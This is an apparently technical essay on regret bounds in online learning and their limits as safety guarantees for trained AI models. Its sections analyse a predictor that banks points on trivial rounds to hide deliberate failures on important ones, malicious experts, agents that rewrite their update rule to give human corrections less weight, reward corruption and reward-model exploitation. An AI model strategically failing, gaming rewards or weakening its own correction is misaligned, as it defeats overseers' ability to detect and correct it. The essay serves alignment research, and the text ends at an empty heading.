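Lower bounds on regret can be stated for every algorithm, but a useful upper bound cannot, because it would have to cover an algorithm that always picks the worst option. Researchers also had no reason to distrust the algorithm. Hedge's update rule takes one line, and anyone can compare it with the proof. Testing is used to catch bugs that make a program depart from the rule.

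The code that trains a neural network may be just as public, but nobody writes the resulting model by hand, and many different models can fit the same training data. Ruling out the worst case that worries alignment researchers would therefore require a different kind of claim.

| | Regret theorem | Safety claim about a trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In words | For every loss sequence, this algorithm has low regret | For every model that training might produce, behavior is acceptable on every input |
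| In symbols | $\forall\,\ell_1,\dots,\ell_T:\ \mathrm{Regret}_T(A) \le B(T)$ | $\forall\, m\in\mathcal{M}\ \ \forall\, x\in\mathcal{X}:\ m(x)$ is acceptable |
| What the designer fixes | The algorithm $A$ | The training procedure, which determines the set of models $\mathcal{M}$ |
| Standard | Total loss, compared with the best comparator | Each output on its own |

Neither claim implies the other. Low regret allows some very bad rounds, as long as they are rare enough. If the only possible model gives the same harmless answer to everything, the safety claim holds, but the model's regret can still grow in proportion to $T$.

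The adversary in the regret theorem needs no motive, because saying that no opponent can push regret above $B(T)$ is the same as saying that regret is at most $B(T)$ on every sequence. If the learner does not randomize, the same bound on ordinary regret holds against an opponent who reacts to its decisions, because the opponent's moves form one of the sequences the theorem already covers. Game language is convenient because decisions and losses alternate. Wu and colleagues, for example, write the regret of the sequential problem as a chain of suprema and infima, one for each move by nature or the learner.

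The claim about models does not mention motives either. If training could produce a model with hostile aims, that model belongs to $\mathcal{M}$, whether or not anyone expects it. To prove the claim, one would have to say what $\mathcal{M}$ contains, which is a question about training that regret theory had no need to ask. (Some formal work does start from an untrusted learner.)

### Forecasting as the correction of past mistakes

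Defensive forecasting shows especially clearly what replaces the assumptions about data. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive forecasting*, introduced the method, and Perdomo and Recht explain it with a simple example. A forecaster gives a probability $p_t$ that the next bit $y_t$ will be 1, and wants the average forecast to match the average outcome. Let $e_t = y_t - p_t$ be the error in round $t$, and let $S_t$ be the sum of the errors so far. Since $S_t = S_{t-1} + e_t$,

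$$S_t^2 - S_{t-1}^2 = 2e_tS_{t-1} + e_t^2.$$

The forecaster predicts 1 if $S_{t-1}$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In the first case $e_t$ cannot be positive, and in the second it cannot be negative, so $2e_tS_{t-1}$ is never positive, whatever the next bit is. The other term, $e_t^2$, is at most 1, so $S_T^2 \le T$ and the average error is at most $1/\sqrt{T}$.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
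| Forecast | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of errors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule just repeats the previous bit, and the average error is at most $1/T$. Its derivation does not assume that the future will resemble the past, although the rule looks like a bet that it will.

The algebra comes from Andrei Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers, which says that averages of many random quantities converge. In his proof, the products that correspond to $2e_tS_{t-1}$ are zero on average because of how the quantities are assumed to be distributed. In defensive forecasting, the forecaster's choice keeps them from being positive. The forecaster's rule replaces the assumption about the data, so the proof depends entirely on the forecaster following it. If the forecaster did the opposite after round 1 and predicted 0 whenever $S_{t-1}$ was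 positive, its average error on a sequence of ones would be 1.

The same approach works for expert advice. With squared loss, the forecaster gives each expert the score $e^{2(L - L_j)}$, where $L$ is its own total loss and $L_j$ is the expert's. It looks for a forecast that would make the sum of the scores the same whether the next bit is 0 or 1, and if there is none, it predicts 0 or 1. Perdomo and Recht show that the sum then never rises above its initial value $N$. Because the scores are positive, no single score can exceed $N$, so regret is at most $\frac12\ln N$. With 1,000 experts, that is about 3.5 for any number of rounds, while Hedge's bound for general losses is 186 after 10,000 rounds.

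In *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, Vovk (2007) even allows the experts' advice to depend on the learner's forecast before the learner commits to it. This dependence must be continuous, so that a small change in the forecast cannot make an expert's advice jump. If the learner can calculate each expert's reaction, it can search for a suitable forecast as before, and the bound is the same. Hedge already allowed untrustworthy experts, and here they can also react to the learner, but the theory still assumes that the rule combining their advice is trustworthy.

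### Is the guarantee an assumption in disguise?

Some statisticians are suspicious of performance guarantees because every guarantee depends on assumptions. A regret bound holds for every sequence, but it only limits how much worse the learner does than the best member of a comparator class. The bound is therefore useful only if some member of the class does well, which depends on future data. On this view, the designer still makes an assumption about the data, hidden in the choice of class.

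Perdomo and Recht accept much of this. They stress that the predictions are only as good as the baseline, and that no one can guarantee a good baseline in advance. Their examples show how little a guarantee can mean. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, a forecaster who repeats the last bit is wrong every time, yet the average forecast almost exactly matches the average outcome. Another algorithm produces upper limits that should hold 90% of the time. It outputs the largest possible value whenever the share of limits that held is at or below 90%, and the smallest otherwise. After 1,000 rounds the share is within 0.1 percentage points of the target, although the algorithm never uses the data.

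Even so, choosing a comparator class differs from making an assumption about data. A theorem that assumes independent draws no longer applies when the draws are dependent, but a regret bound still holds when every expert is poor, and the learner does almost as well as the best of them. With full information, the designer can also add up each expert's losses afterwards to see whether any did well, whereas no finite dataset can establish that its entries were drawn independently. A designer who doubts the class can enlarge it with a relatively small increase in the bound. Going from a thousand experts to a million raises Hedge's bound over 10,000 rounds from 186 to 263.

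So the objection is right about what makes a bound useful, but not about what makes it true. "Assumption-free" is still too strong, because Hedge's bound requires losses within a known range and a learner that applies the update rule exactly, and enlarging the comparator class does not relax either condition.

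## What a regret bound permits if the learner has its own aims

Hedge cannot choose when to fail, because its update rule and the past losses determine its probabilities in every round.

The learner could instead be a black box, such as a trained neural network, where all we know is that its regret stays below some bound. Or it could be Hedge with an expert that wants to cause harm. The same bound can hold in all of these cases, but a black box that satisfies it may work completely differently from Hedge.

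### Earning points on trivial predictions

Christiano's post on Arbital examines the black-box case. It assumes only that a predictor does at least as well overall as any strategy a human could carry out, so the predictor may otherwise behave like an adversary. Suppose it is far better than people at predicting some trivial detail that looks random to them. Each good prediction of that detail adds to its lead over the human strategies. It can then use that lead to offset a completely wrong answer to an important question.

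In an example with 10,000 rounds, 100 are important and the rest are trivial. The best human strategy loses 0.50 on each trivial round, and the predictor loses 0.45. On the important rounds, the human strategy loses nothing and the predictor fails completely.

| | 9,900 trivial rounds | 100 important rounds | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best human strategy | 4,950 | 0 | 4,950 |
| Predictor | 4,455 | 100 | 4,555 |

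The small advantage on trivial rounds adds up to 495, which more than offsets the loss from all 100 failures. The predictor's regret is −395, so it satisfies even a bound of zero. At this rate, 20 trivial rounds offset one failure, so the predictor could fail in one of every 21 rounds forever without its regret becoming positive.

A loose bound permits the same failures without any points. Hedge's regret bound for 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds is 186, which would be enough to allow 100 failures. But the bound grows only with $\sqrt{T}$, so it shrinks as a share of all rounds, whereas points can grow in proportion to $T$.

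The predictor can do this only if it recognizes which questions are important. Christiano considers the behavior very unnatural and thinks it should be possible to assume it away. It would be less surprising in a system that had learned an objective that a few wrong answers could advance, since its record would stay good if it predicted everything else well.

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raised a similar problem in its 2025 research agenda. The team hopes to prove that training methods with enough resources, such as data and training time, produce honest systems. Learning theory would usually guarantee a success rate of $1-\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$, and it treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed. In the worst case for safety, an advanced model could "strategically control the failures".

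With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 10,000 questions, about 100 answers will be wrong. If 100 of the questions are important and failures fall at random, about one important answer will be wrong, and there is roughly a 37% chance that none will be. A model that chooses where to fail could get all 100 important answers wrong without changing its overall success rate.

For high-stakes uses, UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response decides the outcome. This should help if a model is dishonest in only a few of its responses to a question, but not if it recognizes the question and gives the same wrong answer every time.

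### Comparing the predictor with modified versions of itself

Christiano proposes to judge the predictor against simple modifications of itself. One such modification is a team that uses the predictor on trivial questions and human judgment on important ones. In the example above, the team would lose 4,455, 100 less than the predictor. The team matches the predictor on trivial rounds, so the predictor's gains there no longer offset its failures on important ones. The comparator class might contain every strategy that humans could carry out while consulting the predictor, or every linear predictor that uses its outputs as an extra input.

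The bound still leaves room for failures. Hedge's bound for two options and 10,000 rounds is 59, so a predictor that met a bound of that size against itself and the team could still fail on 59 important questions. With 1,000 modifications in the class, a bound of 186 would again permit all 100 failures.

Christiano calls the idea "an unsatisfying approach, to say the least". He does not explain why in the post, but one difficulty is that someone has to think of a modification that would have done better. If people are as bad as the predictor at the important questions, handing those questions to people would not improve the results, so the predictor has no regret. Christiano also warns that online guarantees describe performance only crudely, even for algorithms designed to have them.

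Blum and Mansour study a formal version of this comparison in *From External to Internal Regret*. A modification rule takes the history and the learner's action and returns either the same action or a different one. For example, an investor's client might complain that "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". The definition looks circular because a learner that adopts a modification becomes a different learner, with new modifications of its own.

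Their solution is to run one copy of a no-regret algorithm for each action. Copy $i$ recommends what to play whenever the learner would otherwise play action $i$. Suppose there are two actions, copy 1 recommends action 1 with probability 0.8, and copy 2 recommends action 1 with probability 0.6. The learner looks for a probability $p$ of playing action 1 that following these recommendations would leave unchanged:

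$$p = 0.8\,p + 0.6\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 0.75.$$

Each copy then receives the losses multiplied by the probability of its action. The copies' losses add up to the learner's loss, so if no copy has much regret, no rule for swapping actions would have helped much. With $N$ actions, regret against every such rule is of order $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$.

A designer can build this into a new algorithm but not into a black box. The designer can instead treat the black box as one expert among several and have a trusted algorithm combine their advice.

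### Measuring regret on the rounds that matter

Ordinary regret is a sum over all rounds, so a learner can make up for failures on important rounds with good predictions on trivial ones. Blum and Mansour also bound regret on parts of the sequence, using time selection functions $I$ that give each round $t$ a weight $I(t)$ between 0 and 1. If the weight is 1 on important rounds and 0 elsewhere, good predictions on trivial rounds cannot offset failures on important ones.

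Let $L_{H,I}$ be the learner's total loss weighted by $I$, and let $L_{a,I}$ be the same for expert $a$. With $N$ experts and $M$ time selection functions, their algorithm satisfies

$$L_{H,I} \le L_{a,I} + O\!\left(\sqrt{L_{\min,I}\,\ln(NM)} + \ln(NM)\right)$$

for every $a$ and every $I$, where $L_{\min,I}$ is the weighted loss of the expert that did best under $I$. On 100 important rounds, $L_{\min,I}$ is at most 100, so the excess loss is of order 10, apart from constants and logarithms. The number of trivial rounds does not enter the bound.

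The excess is even smaller if some expert is very good on the important rounds. The algorithm keeps a weight for each pair of an expert and a time selection function,

$$w_{a,I} = \beta^{\,L_{a,I}-\beta L_{H,I}},$$

where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can differ between time selection functions. The sum of these weights starts at $NM$ and never rises, so no single weight can exceed $NM$. Taking logarithms gives

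$$\beta L_{H,I} \le L_{a,I} + \frac{\ln(NM)}{\ln(1/\beta)}.$$

Suppose the two experts are the predictor and the human strategy from the example, and that one time selection function picks out all rounds and the other only the important rounds. The human strategy loses nothing on the important rounds. Setting $\beta = 1/e$ for those rounds limits the algorithm's loss on them to $e\ln 4$, or about 3.8, whereas the predictor alone lost 100.

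The algorithm has to know each round's weight before it makes its decision, although the weight may depend on the history. A designer who is unsure which rounds will matter can list many candidates, since the bound depends on $M$ only through its logarithm. But the bound guarantees nothing if the list covers every possible set of 100 rounds out of 10,000. The logarithm of the number of such sets is about 557, which makes the square-root term alone about 236, more than the 100 that the learner could lose. A black box that answers directly can therefore fail on important questions that the designer did not foresee, and so can the combination if it follows the black box on those questions.

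A designer could ask the experts which rounds matter instead of listing sets of rounds. *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (2014) shows that time selection functions are essentially equivalent to experts who report how confident they are in each round. So the human expert could mark important rounds by reporting full confidence in them and none in the others.

The approach can also be combined with modification rules. For $K$ rules and $M$ time selection functions, Blum and Mansour obtain regret of order $\sqrt{TN\ln(MK)}$. Khot and Ponnuswami's *Minimizing Wide Range Regret with Time Selection Functions* improves this to $\sqrt{T\ln|S|}$ for any list $S$ of (function, rule) pairs. Both rates depend on the total number of rounds $T$. When $T$ is 10,000, $\sqrt{T}$ is already 100, so neither rate gives useful protection for 100 important rounds.

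### A harmful expert inside the pool

Suppose the learner uses Hedge and one of its experts betrays it. If that expert has a share $p$ of the weight and loses 1 while all the others lose 0, the learner loses $p$. One betrayal therefore adds at most 1, the maximum loss in a round, to the learner's loss. The update rule then reduces the expert's weight, and the expert cannot prevent this.

Repeated betrayals do more damage, because Hedge shifts weight slowly away from an expert with a large lead. Suppose its two experts are the predictor and the human strategy, and the 100 important rounds come last, when the predictor leads by 495. At the learning rate suited to 10,000 rounds, the predictor keeps more than 99.9% of the weight throughout its 100 failures, so Hedge also loses almost 100 on the important rounds. The same points argument therefore applies to an expert inside the pool, even though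 Hedge follows its rule exactly.

The harm a betrayal can do also depends on how bad a single round can be. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) note in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that any bounded loss can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. But if losses can be as large as $B$, the regret bound becomes $B\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. Suppose one of 10,000 decisions could incur a loss of 1,000 and every other decision a loss of at most 1. With 1,000 experts, the bound rises from 186 to about 186,000, although the learner could lose no more than 10,999 in total.

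*Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (2020) studies how much loss a malicious expert can cause a learner that uses multiplicative weights. One expert is honest and predicts correctly with probability $\mu$. The malicious expert knows the true outcome and chooses whether to reveal it or lie, aiming to maximize the learner's loss. If it must plan all its lies before the game, the learner's average loss approaches $1-\mu$, the same as the honest expert's.

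*Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) studies a malicious expert that lies when its weight is high and tells the truth when its weight is low. While telling the truth, it regains weight whenever the honest expert is wrong. Suppose the honest expert is right with probability $\mu = 0.8$, and each mistake halves an expert's weight before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The malicious expert starts with half of the weight and lies until its share falls to a third, then tells the truth until its share returns to a half. This strategy raises the learner's average loss from 0.200 to about 0.227, which adds about 267 to the total loss over 10,000 rounds. No strategy can raise the average above $1-\mu^2 = 0.36$ in the long run.

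Bayraktar and colleagues conclude that multiplicative weights cannot resist a malicious expert, which holds for a fixed learning rate as the game gets longer. Halving a weight after every mistake amounts to a learning rate of 0.69, at which Hedge's bound allows an excess loss of 867 over 10,000 rounds. They also prove that a learning rate that decreases over time brings the average loss back to $1-\mu$. The proof applies the standard regret bound, which holds whatever the malicious expert does and limits the excess loss to 118 over 10,000 rounds.

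Experts can also distort their advice to gain influence, without wanting to cause harm. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, give the example of pollsters whose ratings affect their future business. If the loss is the distance between forecast and outcome, an expert who thinks an event has a 49% chance does best by reporting 0%. A second expert who is certain of the event reports 100%. Their true beliefs favor the event on average, but their reports are evenly split. The usual regret bound still holds for the reports, but no natural algorithm has vanishing average regret with this loss when regret is measured against the experts' true beliefs.

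With other losses, such as squared error, a designer can remove the incentive to misreport. In Freeman and colleagues' algorithm, each expert in effect bets a fraction of its weight on doing better than the weighted average. An expert that cares only about its weight in the next round does best by reporting what it believes. The algorithm's regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for $K$ experts over $T$ rounds, or about 526 for 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds.

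For experts that plan further ahead, there is an algorithm that makes honesty optimal, but only simulations suggest that its average regret shrinks. In either case, the incentive works only on experts that want influence for its own sake. An expert that wants influence for a single betrayal could give honest advice until the important round, and the algorithm would give it more weight in the meantime.

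### Learners that edit their own update rule

All of these proofs assume that the learner cannot control its update rule. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) considers agents that can rewrite theirs. In one example, an agent that learns from task rewards and human corrections repeatedly edits its update rule to give corrections less weight. It still looks competent and keeps improving at its task, but each correction changes it less than the one before.

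Such an edit can make regret grow in proportion to $T$. Suppose Hedge has two experts and plays 10,000 rounds, alternating between tasks and corrections. Expert 1 loses 0 on each task and 1 on each correction, while expert 2 loses 0.1 on each task and 0 on each correction. Expert 2 loses 500 in total, and unmodified Hedge would lose at most 559. If Hedge ignores the losses from corrections, it moves its weight to expert 1 and loses about 4,700. This doesn't contradict the regret theorem, which assumes that Hedge updates on every loss.

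Wang and colleagues illustrate the concern with a small experiment on synthetic data. They train a classifier to a fixed optimization budget, continue training well past it, and give both versions the same corrections. Before the corrections, the two versions have nearly the same test accuracy, 91.7% and 91.5%. The corrections produce a gain of 0.0050 in the first version and 0.0044 in the second. This is weak evidence, since the difference is small compared with the reported spreads of ±0.0039 and ±0.0033. The classifier also never edits its own update rule, so the experiment is at best an analogy.

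An agent that switches between update rules is still an algorithm, so a regret bound could in principle cover it. If it chooses from a fixed list of rules, a designer could treat each rule as an expert and run Hedge over the list, but the agent must be unable to edit Hedge itself. Wang and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their own safeguard, a check that rejects any edit that would make the agent harder to correct, is useless if the agent can rewrite it.

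*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, examines which edits preserve an agent's ability to learn at all, assuming independent draws from a fixed distribution. Its main theorem is that the usual learning guarantees still hold exactly when the set of all predictors the agent could reach through its edits has limited capacity, for example a finite VC dimension.

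One of their examples is an agent that classifies numbers by the sign of a polynomial and can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this seems to help. Each increase may improve the fit to the data it has, but without a limit on the degree, no fixed amount of data guarantees good predictions on new examples. They therefore propose accepting an edit only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a limit that depends on the amount of training data.

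This safeguard does not carry over to adversarial data. Polynomials of degree 1 already include all thresholds on an interval, and an adversary with unlimited precision can defeat any learner on that class. A degree limit strict enough for independent draws may therefore give no regret guarantee, even if the agent never edits itself again.

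## When the observed loss is not the intended objective

A learner can follow its update rule exactly and still perform poorly on its designer's objective if the losses it observes are wrong. An observed loss might be a user's rating, a sensor reading or the output of a trained model, which only approximates the true loss the designer cares about. Regret theorems apply to the observed losses, so their implications for the true losses depend on how far the two can differ.

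### Errors that do not average out

Let $\ell_t(x)$ be the true loss of decision $x$ in round $t$, and let $\tilde\ell_t(x)$ be the loss that the learner observes. Suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. The learner's true loss is then at most $\varepsilon$ above its observed loss, and the true loss of a comparator $u$ is at most $\varepsilon$ below its observed loss:

$$\ell_t(x_t) - \ell_t(u) \le \big(\tilde\ell_t(x_t) + \varepsilon\big) - \big(\tilde\ell_t(u) - \varepsilon\big).$$

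Adding up the rounds for the comparator with the lowest true loss gives

$$\text{true regret} \le \text{observed regret} + 2\varepsilon T.$$

With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's bound on observed regret is 107. If $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the error term adds 1,000. The bound on average regret is then about 0.11 per round, and it stays above 0.1 however long the game lasts. The error term exceeds the bound on observed regret in any game of more than about 115 rounds.

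True regret can really be this high. Suppose two experts have the same losses in every round:

| | True loss | Observed loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert A | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Expert B | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Over 10,000 rounds, always following A gives an observed loss 100 lower than always following B, but a true loss 900 higher. No algorithm can detect the higher true loss from the observed losses, however long it runs.

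Errors in the observed losses do the most damage when they persistently favor one decision over another. Large errors are harmless if they do not favor any decision. Exp3's estimated losses can be off by more than 1, but the errors average out to zero for each decision. An error that raises every loss by the same amount cancels out of the regret. The number of affected rounds also matters. If the limit on the error varies from round to round, $2\varepsilon T$ becomes twice the sum of the limits, so 100 rounds of completely false losses add at most 200 to the regret, however long the game lasts.

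### Users who report false losses

Services that learn from user feedback can face persistent errors of this kind, because some users may lie. In his thesis, Christiano gives the example of a merchant who pays for good reviews on a marketplace that recommends merchants. In each round, the algorithm receives the user's identity, makes a recommendation and then receives the loss the user reports. Manipulators may coordinate with each other and know exactly how the algorithm works.

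The total reported loss is a poor measure of performance here, because manipulators can report low losses that offset the high losses of honest users. Christiano therefore counts regret only on the rounds with honest users, relative to the best single expert for those users, even though the learner does not know which users are honest.

Suppose 1,000 users each make 1,000 decisions, and 100 of the users work for merchant B. There are two experts, one for each merchant, and users report a loss for both.

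| | Merchant A | Merchant B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True loss for honest users | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Loss that manipulators report | 1 | 0 |
| Average of all reports | 0.55 | 0.54 |

If Hedge pools all the reports, it moves nearly all of its weight to B, and each honest user loses almost 100 more than with A. In general, when each user makes $k$ decisions, a share $\alpha$ of manipulators can add regret of order $k\alpha$ per user. Christiano's algorithm reduces this to order $\sqrt{k\alpha}$, which is 10 in the example, ignoring constants, so the extra regret per decision tends to zero as users make more decisions. $\sqrt{k\alpha}$ is smaller than $k\alpha$ only when $k$ is above $1/\alpha$, which is ten decisions per user in the example.

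The algorithm uses sleeping experts, an older technique that lets an expert sit out some rounds. A sleeping expert does not influence the decision. The algorithm assigns it the learner's own loss for that round, so sitting out does not change its standing relative to the learner. The learner then does almost as well as each expert on the rounds when that expert was awake.

Manipulators could do no damage if every expert slept whenever a manipulator was active. A designer who doesn't know who the manipulators are could make a copy of each expert for every possible set of honest users. With 1,000 users, there would be $2^{1000}$ copies of each expert. The regret would be tolerable, because it depends only on the logarithm of this number, but no computer could store the weights.

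Christiano instead gives each expert $x$ its own online learning algorithm, called a filter. The filter chooses a number $z_t(x)$ between 0 (asleep) and 1 (awake) for the current user, and its loss is

$$z_t(x)\,\big(\tilde\ell_t(x) - \bar\ell_t\big),$$

where $\bar\ell_t$ is the average reported loss of the experts that are awake. This is negative when expert $x$ does better than average. The filter therefore learns to keep the expert awake for users with whom it does well and to put it to sleep for the rest. In the example, the expert for A sleeps when manipulators are active, and the expert for B sleeps when honest users are active, so honest users get A. The algorithm never has to decide who is lying.

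The proof combines two regret bounds:

1. Because the filter has low regret, an expert beats the learner while awake by nearly as much as it would have if it had been awake only for honest users.
2. Because the learner has low regret, no expert can beat it by much while awake.

So no expert can beat the learner by much on the honest users' rounds. The argument works for every group of users at once, so it doesn't require a definition of honesty. The group could also be people with similar tastes.

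Information about who knows whom can strengthen the bound. If each user has $d$ connections, Christiano replaces $\alpha$ with roughly the share of honest users' connections that lead to manipulators, plus a term of order $(\ln d)/d$. If each user has 1,000 connections and 0.1% of honest users' connections lead to manipulators, the bound in the example falls from 10 to about 3. The improvement depends on honest users rarely connecting with manipulators.

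Pooling data helps much less under bandit feedback, where users report only on the option they received. Christiano proves that with $S$ options, no algorithm can protect every group until each user has made on the order of $S$ decisions. By then, the users could have learned about as much separately. He also warns that enough manipulators can still do great damage in total, and suggests entry fees as a possible remedy.

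In this model, the adversary controls part of the feedback but remains outside the learner, which includes the filters.

### Corrupted rewards

Feedback can also become wrong because of what the learner does. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions that change the state of its environment and tries to maximize reward, the opposite of loss. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models agents whose observed reward differs from the true reward in some states. In one example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. In a hypothetical example, a house robot gets the maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor.

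The inequality with $2\varepsilon T$ does not help in these cases, because $\varepsilon$ would have to be close to 1. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming a small upper bound on the error, but all of their examples violate that assumption. They measure regret in true reward, against a policy that knows the true rewards.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if any reward function could be the true one and any corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and either both observations are correct or both are reversed. The robot observes the same rewards in both cases, so it behaves the same way. If it spends a share $p$ of its time in the shower, its average regret is $1-p$ in the first case and $p$ in the second, and one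 of these is at least 1/2. The general proof pairs every environment with one in which the true rewards are reversed.

They then make the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have a high true reward. Two corrupt states are still enough to make an agent that maximizes observed reward fail, because the worst state can look best while the best state looks worst. If $n$ states could be corrupt, the agent's average regret approaches $1 - 1/n$, which is 0.99 per step when $n = 100$.

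Knowing about the corruption does not solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues also study a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximizes its expected true reward. Once it has explored every state, it settles in the one its prior beliefs favor. For almost any prior, there is an environment where the agent observes the same rewards but that state is the worst, so its regret is nearly the highest possible even though its objective is correct.

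The agent can observe a state's reward only by visiting that state, so its only evidence about a corrupt state comes from the corrupt state itself. Everitt and colleagues show that feedback from other states can solve this problem, as when a person carefully evaluates a situation that the agent is no longer in. If at most $q$ states are corrupt and the agent can get reports on a given state from more than $2q$ different states, most of those reports must be correct. With two corrupt states, for example, five reports are enough. When this condition holds for every state, the agent can learn all the true rewards, and its average regret tends to zero.

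Majority voting works here because the error depends on where the agent receives the report. A mistake in the evaluator's own judgment could appear in every report, and the vote would then confirm it. (Fallible human judges create a similar problem in debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other.)

### Why low test error does not ensure low regret

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people compare pairs of outputs and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The language model, which is the policy, is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Designers can test the reward model on comparisons it has not seen. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) shows that if the expected test error is low enough, the policy's worst-case regret is also low. But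 for any fixed test error, there are realistic data distributions that allow high regret.

These results are compatible because the data distribution affects how low the error must be. Test error is an average over the data, whereas the $\varepsilon$ in the earlier inequality bounds the error on every possible decision.

Suppose one type of output makes up 0.1% of the data. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 1. Every other output has a true reward of 0.5, which the model predicts exactly. The model's average error on the data is only 0.001. A policy that maximizes the model's score always produces the rare output, so its regret is 0.5 per decision.

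If every output has a probability of at least $p$ in the data and the average error is $\delta$, no single error can exceed $\delta/p$. Average regret is then at most $2\delta/p$ for a policy that maximizes the score. With $p = 0.001$, keeping this bound below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00005. For a fixed $\delta$, the guarantee disappears once some output has a probability of $\delta$ or less, because the model can be completely wrong about that output. A language model can produce so many outputs that nearly all of them have probabilities far below $\delta$.

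*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* attributes the problem mainly to the change in distribution during optimization, as training moves the policy toward outputs that were rare in the data. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original policy, but the paper proves that similar problems remain. The usual penalty is the same entropy-based divergence that turns mirror descent into Hedge. With a penalty weight of $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its predicted reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the original policy matches the data in the example, the bad output's probability rises from 0.1% to about 13% at $\beta = 0.1$, and to about 96% at $\beta = 0.05$.

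New feedback would probably correct this mistake, since people would soon see the bad output and rate it poorly. A reward model that stays fixed while the policy changes is not corrected this way.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the designer's preferences a reward function must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it. Their main theorem gives a lower bound on this information and does not bound regret over repeated rounds.

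Marklund and colleagues compare an untrained policy with a highly capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward function. The untrained policy is useless but mostly harmless, because causing serious damage takes competence. The capable agent is far more dangerous, since it may rearrange the world in ways unrelated to what the designer wants. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V$ between the two agents' performance levels.

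Let $v$ be the average value of optimizing the best arbitrary reward function, plus half a standard deviation. Let $a$ be the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. To reach the threshold, the reward function must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{a}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{v} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-v}\right]$$

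bits of information about the true rewards. The expression in brackets grows as good outcomes become rarer and therefore harder to identify. The factor $1/a$ appears because any one good outcome may be unattainable, so the designer has to identify many alternatives.

With $V = 0.5$ and $v = 0.01$, the brackets contribute about 2.3 bits. If $a$ is one in a billion, the total is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is small for a machine learning dataset. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger requirement in their example of a coding agent because they suppose that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the designer needs millions or billions of outcomes. But the expression in brackets grows only with the logarithm of $1/v$. For it to reach a terabyte, $v$ would have to be about $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. Such a small $v$ might be reasonable if nearly all possible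 outcomes are meaningless noise, but it is a strong assumption.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a two-hour blackout is bad would reveal nothing about a three-hour one. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share the same reward, but the groups are still independent. Human preferences are much more regular, and Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. The theorem makes precise how a capable agent could fail with an incomplete objective, but it is weaker evidence that real reward functions contain too little information.

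Their last theorem suggests limiting how hard the agent optimizes. The agent again receives a penalty for moving away from a starting policy. Under a mild condition, for any positive amount of information, some combination of reward function and optimization strength does better than the untrained policy. This proves that a suitable strength exists, but a designer would still have to find it. Everitt and colleagues similarly conclude that randomization can make an agent more robust when high-reward states far outnumber corrupt ones.

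### Wrong losses and wrong learned objectives

A learner can minimize the observed loss exactly and still have high regret under the true loss. In the example with two experts, always following A minimizes the observed loss, but its true regret is 900. Better optimization makes this kind of failure worse if it helps the learner find decisions whose observed loss is lower than their true loss.

An agent can learn the wrong objective even when every observed loss is correct. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, the reward matches what the designer wants, so the error $\varepsilon$ is zero. The agent may still learn to look for red objects, because every door in training is red.

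The two problems need different remedies. Filtering out manipulators, collecting reports from several places and improving the reward model can all bring the observed loss closer to the true loss. They would not help the agent that looks for red objects, because its feedback is already correct. Training it in mazes with blue doors could help, though perhaps not if it is deceptively aligned.

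## Irreversible harm and the low-stakes argument

The low-stakes argument in AI alignment holds that a good objective and an ordinary learning algorithm are enough, even if the system has learned the wrong aim, provided that training never stops and no short run of decisions can do much damage. For example, an agent that has learned to look for red objects instead of doors behaves correctly until it meets a blue door. If it is still in training, it goes to the wrong place and gets no reward, and the next update makes that choice less likely, so the designer does not need to foresee blue doors.

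In a low-stakes setting, a few decisions never matter much, and only the long-run total counts. "Long-run" means over a period much longer than designers need to collect new data and retrain the system. The setting therefore excludes systems that could quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training.

### The argument step by step

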